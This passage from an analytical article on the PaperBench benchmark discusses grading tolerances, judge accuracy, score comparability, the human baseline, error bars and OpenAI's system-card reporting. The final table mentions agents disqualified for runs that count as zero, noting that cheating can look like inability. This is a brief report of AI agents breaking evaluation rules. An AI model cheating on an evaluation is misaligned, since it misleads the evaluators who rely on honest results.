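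When the tolerance is tight, correct replications can often miss by chance. Suppose repeated runs of correct code have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a leaf accepts results within one point of the published number. If the published number equals the long-run average, about 32% of correct runs will miss. If it came from a lucky run one point above the average, about 52% will miss. An evaluator could set a better tolerance by running the original code with several seeds, if that code exists and works.

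PaperBench's graders are more forgiving because they look for general trends, but a trend can also be hard to match if it has to hold in every setup. The leaf on the frequency prior, for example, requires the average F1 score to drop in each one. If there were ten setups and a correct run had an independent 90% chance of showing the drop in each, it would show all ten drops only about 35% of the time.

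### Which error dominates

No published data show how accurate PaperBench scores are at different levels, so what follows is inferred from the evidence on each kind of error.

Below about 25%, the score probably overstates progress. At that level, most of the credit is likely to be for code that never ran, and the judge's mistakes tend to raise low scores. A complete replication that crashed in the rerun is unlikely to score this low, because correct code alone would usually earn about half of the points. A complete replication could still score this low if, for example, the rubric gives code little weight or the agent forgets to commit its files. In the setup that made it use all its time, o1 scored 21%, 0% and 29% on its three runs of the paper on physics-informed networks. Uncommitted files could explain the zero, but a crash in the rerun couldn't, since any correct code would still have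 earned credit.

A score between about 40% and 60% could understate or overstate progress. A score of 50% could come from a nearly finished replication with one broken line, or from plausible code that would give the wrong answer if it ran. The scores by requirement type help distinguish these cases. If the code score is high and the execution score is close to zero, the evaluator should read the rerun log and try a small repair. If the experiments ran but the results don't match, a quick repair is much less likely to help.

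Above about 80%, the score probably understates how much of the work is correct. The judge's mistakes tend to lower high scores, and correct work can also lose points to narrowly worded requirements and tight tolerances. A perfect replication could score 85%, but so could one that failed to reproduce the paper's main finding, which may be worth only a few points in a large rubric. An evaluator has to read the failed leaves to tell which happened, and at this level there are few enough for a person to check them all.

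## Comparing and reporting scores

In April 2025, OpenAI published several PaperBench scores for a single model, o1. They range from 13.2% to 43.4%, depending on the conditions.

| Conditions | Papers | o1's score |
|---|---|---|
| Free to stop early, at most 12 hours | 20 | 13.2% |
| No web browsing, no stated time limit | 20 | 23% |
| Made to work for 12 hours | 20 | 24.4% |
| Made to work for 36 hours | 20 | 26.0% |
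| The three papers in the human baseline | 3 | 26.6% |
| Code Development leaves only (Code-Dev) | 20 | 43.4% |

The 23% comes from OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, which doesn't mention a subset of papers. The rest come from Starace and colleagues. A new agent that scored 25% could look almost twice as good as o1 or slightly worse, depending on which row it is compared with.

### Conditions that have to match

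The choice of papers can change a score substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 26.9% on the ten PaperBench papers where it did best and 12.7% on the other ten. *DeepCode* reports an average of 73.5% for its system on all 20 papers in Code-Dev, but 84.8% on the five papers it used for a comparison with commercial coding agents. One of those agents, Claude Code, scored 58.7% on the same five. Comparing that 58.7% with DeepCode's 20-paper average would understate the gap between the two systems by 11 points.

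In a small subset, one paper can also account for most of an apparent improvement. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* tests whether agents write better code when they can consult a library of techniques and working snippets from related papers. With o3-mini in OpenAI's simpler agent software, the library raised the average score on five papers by 6.7 points. One of the five, a study of how training makes a language model less toxic, gained 24.3 points, while the other four gained an average of 2.3.

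Scores must also cover the same requirement types to be comparable. The introduction to *DeepCode* gives replication scores of 42.4% for o1 and 72.4% for human experts, but both count only the Code Development leaves. The overall scores were 26.0% for o1 and 41.4% for the humans. The human scores cover three papers, while o1's cover 20.

Agent software and working time can reverse a ranking. When agents could stop early, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. When Starace and colleagues removed that option and prompted the agents to work in small steps, o1 scored 24.4% and Claude scored 16.1%. They suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have scored higher than o1 if they had prevented early stopping without changing the prompts. The Inspect Evals version of the benchmark changes other conditions. By default, it stops an agent after six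 hours or 100 messages, and it leaves out the original's regular reminders about the time and committing files.

Some researchers report the average of several attempts and others report the best. Averaging Claude's three runs on each paper gives 19.8%, while taking the best of the three gives 25.3%. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* reports the best of three one-hour attempts, and o3-mini scored 24.6% this way on its five papers without the library. In the original tests, o3-mini averaged 16.4% on the code leaves of all 20 papers, with 12 hours per attempt. The higher score came from much shorter attempts, so the difference is probably due to how attempts were counted and which papers were chosen.

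The judge model's effect is harder to correct for because it depends on the submission. Suppose one judge passes 85% of the leaves that a submission meets and 5% of those it doesn't, and a better judge passes 95% and 2%. An attempt with a true score of 70% gets 61% from the weaker judge and 67% from the better one. Real judges differ at least this much. In Starace and colleagues' test on human-graded submissions, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.73 and o1 had 0.84.

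This makes it hard to measure progress from year to year. In April 2026, *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 29.5% across all 20 papers when running GPT-5.5 and graded by GPT-5.4. That is only five points above o1's 12-hour score from 2025, which o3-mini graded. GPT-5.4 may be a stricter judge, and the agents' working conditions may also have differed. Comparisons within the 2026 paper are more reliable because it tests OpenAI's two original agent setups under the same protocol as its own system. That system beat the better of the two by 9.9 points with one model and 11.2 with another.

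An evaluator can separate the effect of a new judge from real progress by regrading old submissions with that judge. At the 2026 price of about $832 for 20 submissions, regrading three runs per paper would cost about $2,500. Regrading is possible only if someone has kept the submissions and the output of their reruns.

Finally, the evaluators have to treat crashes the same way. PaperCoder scored 28% after a language model had debugged its crashes, so its score isn't comparable with that of an agent whose script runs only once on a clean machine.

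### The human baseline

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning, from universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. Each had passed a CV review and a technical test. The study covered four papers, with three independent attempts at each, and participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about replicating.

The participants worked part-time over four weeks, usually with the same type of GPU as the agents. They could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot but not the blacklisted websites. After one week, the evaluators graded all three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue. Participants recorded their hours on a timesheet and counted time when their experiments ran unattended, for instance overnight, so the 48 hours in the published result were not all human labor.

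The attempt on one of the four papers ended at 24 hours, so the 48-hour result covers only the other three, which concern simulation-based inference, functional reward encodings and a technique for keeping language models on topic. The best human attempts averaged 41.4% on these three papers, and o1 scored 26.6%.

o1 would have beaten the humans if the comparison had stopped earlier. It led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score mostly leveled off after the first hour. The human scores rose slowly, perhaps because people spent the first hours reading the paper, and overtook o1's after 24 hours.

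The comparison also favors the humans, because their score comes from the best of three attempts while o1's appears to be an average of three runs. In o1's 12-hour runs on these papers, counting only the best run raises its average from 20.0% to 25.6%. If its 36-hour runs varied as much, its best-of-three score would be about 32%, and the human lead would shrink from 15 points to about nine. But the evaluators chose the best human attempt after only a week, so they may have stopped one that would have finished higher.

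The human baseline of 41.4% covers only three papers, so it can't be fairly compared with an agent's average on all 20. The three papers seem to have been harder than average for o1, which scored 6.9% on them when it was free to stop early, compared with 13.2% overall. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were about average (19.4% against 19.8%). People might have scored higher on the other papers, or lower, since they felt confident about these three. An average of 45% on all 20 papers therefore would not show that an agent beats the human baseline. Its developers would need to report its score on the same three papers, ideally with the same time limit and the best of three attempts. Even then, the human score comes from one selected attempt at each paper and has no error bar.

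### Claims that agents beat experts

*DeepCode* claims to surpass PhD-level experts. Its system averaged 75.9% ± 4.5 on the three papers from the human baseline, against 72.4% for the best human attempts. Parts of this comparison are fair, or even generous to the humans, since it uses the same papers and compares the system's average over three runs with the best human attempts.

But both figures cover only code. The human submissions also had to run, and they scored far lower on execution and results than on code. DeepCode's system runs and debugs its code while it works, but the evaluation graded the files without a clean rerun, so it has no execution or results scores. The human participants were also attempting the full benchmark and presumably spent some of their 48 hours running experiments, which earned them nothing on the code leaves.

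The 3.5-point lead is smaller than the stated uncertainty in the system's score. The judge, o3-mini, was least accurate on these leaves, and it receives slightly different instructions in Code-Dev. The system also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model whose training data may have included the papers' original code.

The result does show that by late 2025 an agent could write code for these papers that an automated judge rated about as highly as the best human code, a large improvement on o1. To find out whether the agent was better at replicating the papers, someone would have to rerun its submissions and grade the remaining leaves.

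### Uncertainty over runs and papers

Starace and colleagues report an average score of 21.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a standard error of 0.8 points. This standard error estimates how much the average would typically change if someone repeated the runs on the same 20 papers. It doesn't include the variation from choosing different papers.

Their paper-by-paper results allow a check. Claude's average over three runs goes from 5.4% on a paper about reinforcement learning to 41.4% on one about statistical inference. The standard deviation of the 20 averages is 8.9 points, so the standard error across papers is

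8.9 ÷ √20 = 2.0 points

The standard error of 2.0 points is two and a half times the published figure of 0.8. It already includes most of the variation between runs, so the two should not be added together. A 95% interval based on it extends about four points either side of the average. The 0.8 is the right kind of error bar for estimating how Claude would score if it attempted these 20 papers again, and the 2.0 is better for estimating how it would score on similar papers.

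The 0.8 is also slightly too small. It matches a formula that divides by the number of runs, but the usual formula for a small sample divides by one less than that, which gives 1.0 with three runs.

Claude's three runs over all the papers averaged 18.2%, 21.7% and 19.6%, which gives a mean of 19.8% rather than the headline 21.0%. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, and the run averages for o1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini match their headline scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash's headline score of 3.2% is the average of its first two runs only, and including the third would raise it to about 4.5%. These differences don't change the main findings, but they show why evaluators should publish the individual runs.

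When two agents attempt the same papers, an evaluator should calculate the difference in their scores on each paper, then find the standard error of those differences. This removes some of the variation from papers being hard for both agents. In the setup that let agents stop early, Claude scored higher than o1 on 15 of the 20 papers and led by an average of 6.6 points across all 20, with a standard error of 2.0. Treating the two averages as independent would give a standard error of 2.6. Claude's lead in that setup is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of papers, although changing the agent software reversed it.

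### PaperBench in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has used PaperBench in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, as one of several tests of whether a model could speed up AI research. In the April 2025 card, OpenAI reported 24% for o4-mini and 18% for o3, counting one attempt per paper. It turned off web browsing because information about the papers is available online.

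By late 2025, OpenAI had switched to a subset for the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, using only the ten papers that each need less than 10 GB of external data. The card still describes the benchmark as having 20 papers and 8,316 gradable tasks, so readers could easily mistake the result for a score on all 20. A score on these ten papers isn't comparable with the 24% from April. Using ten randomly chosen papers instead of all 20 would typically change Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average by about two points, and choosing papers for their small datasets could change it more.

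In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored one point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same ten papers. The two models may have had different settings, since the GPT-5.2 card lists high reasoning effort and the earlier card lists extra high. The gap is also too small to interpret. Repeated runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same paper had a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. If two equally good agents varied that much and each attempted ten papers once, their averages would typically differ by about three points by chance.

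Later that month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had beaten both models, this time with extra high effort. The text gives only the ranking, and the scores are in a chart. The text doesn't name the judge, the ten papers or the time limits, or break down the scores by requirement type. Readers can't tell from the report whether any model reproduced a result.

PaperBench no longer appears among the tests of AI research ability in the March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The three tests OpenAI lists there are all pass/fail: changing an internal codebase, diagnosing past research problems, and earning at least a bronze medal in data science competitions.

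### What to report

Anyone who publishes a score should also report the papers, the agent software, the time limits, the number of attempts and the rules for the rerun. The table lists what else a reader needs and gives each item for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2025 result in the setup that let the model stop early.

| Item | Reason to report it | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | It allows comparison with other agents tested under the same conditions | 21.0% in the headline, 19.8% from the individual runs |
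| Scores by requirement type | The same total can come from unrun code or from working experiments | Code 35.4%, execution 1.8%, results 0.7% |
| Full rate and its threshold | An average can rise without any paper being finished, and the rate depends on the pass mark | 0 of 60 runs above 90%; the best run scored 45.9% |
| Number of results matched | A weighted percentage doesn't show how many findings the agent reproduced, or which | Not published |
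| Spread over papers and runs | Readers can tell whether a lead is larger than chance variation | 5.4% to 41.4% by paper; 18.2% to 21.7% by run |
| Judge and its version | A different judge can change the score of the same submission | o3-mini, January 2025 version, high reasoning effort |
| Disqualified runs | Each one counts as zero, so cheating can look like inability | None; Gemini 2.0 Flash had six, DeepSeek-R1 three and GPT-4o one |
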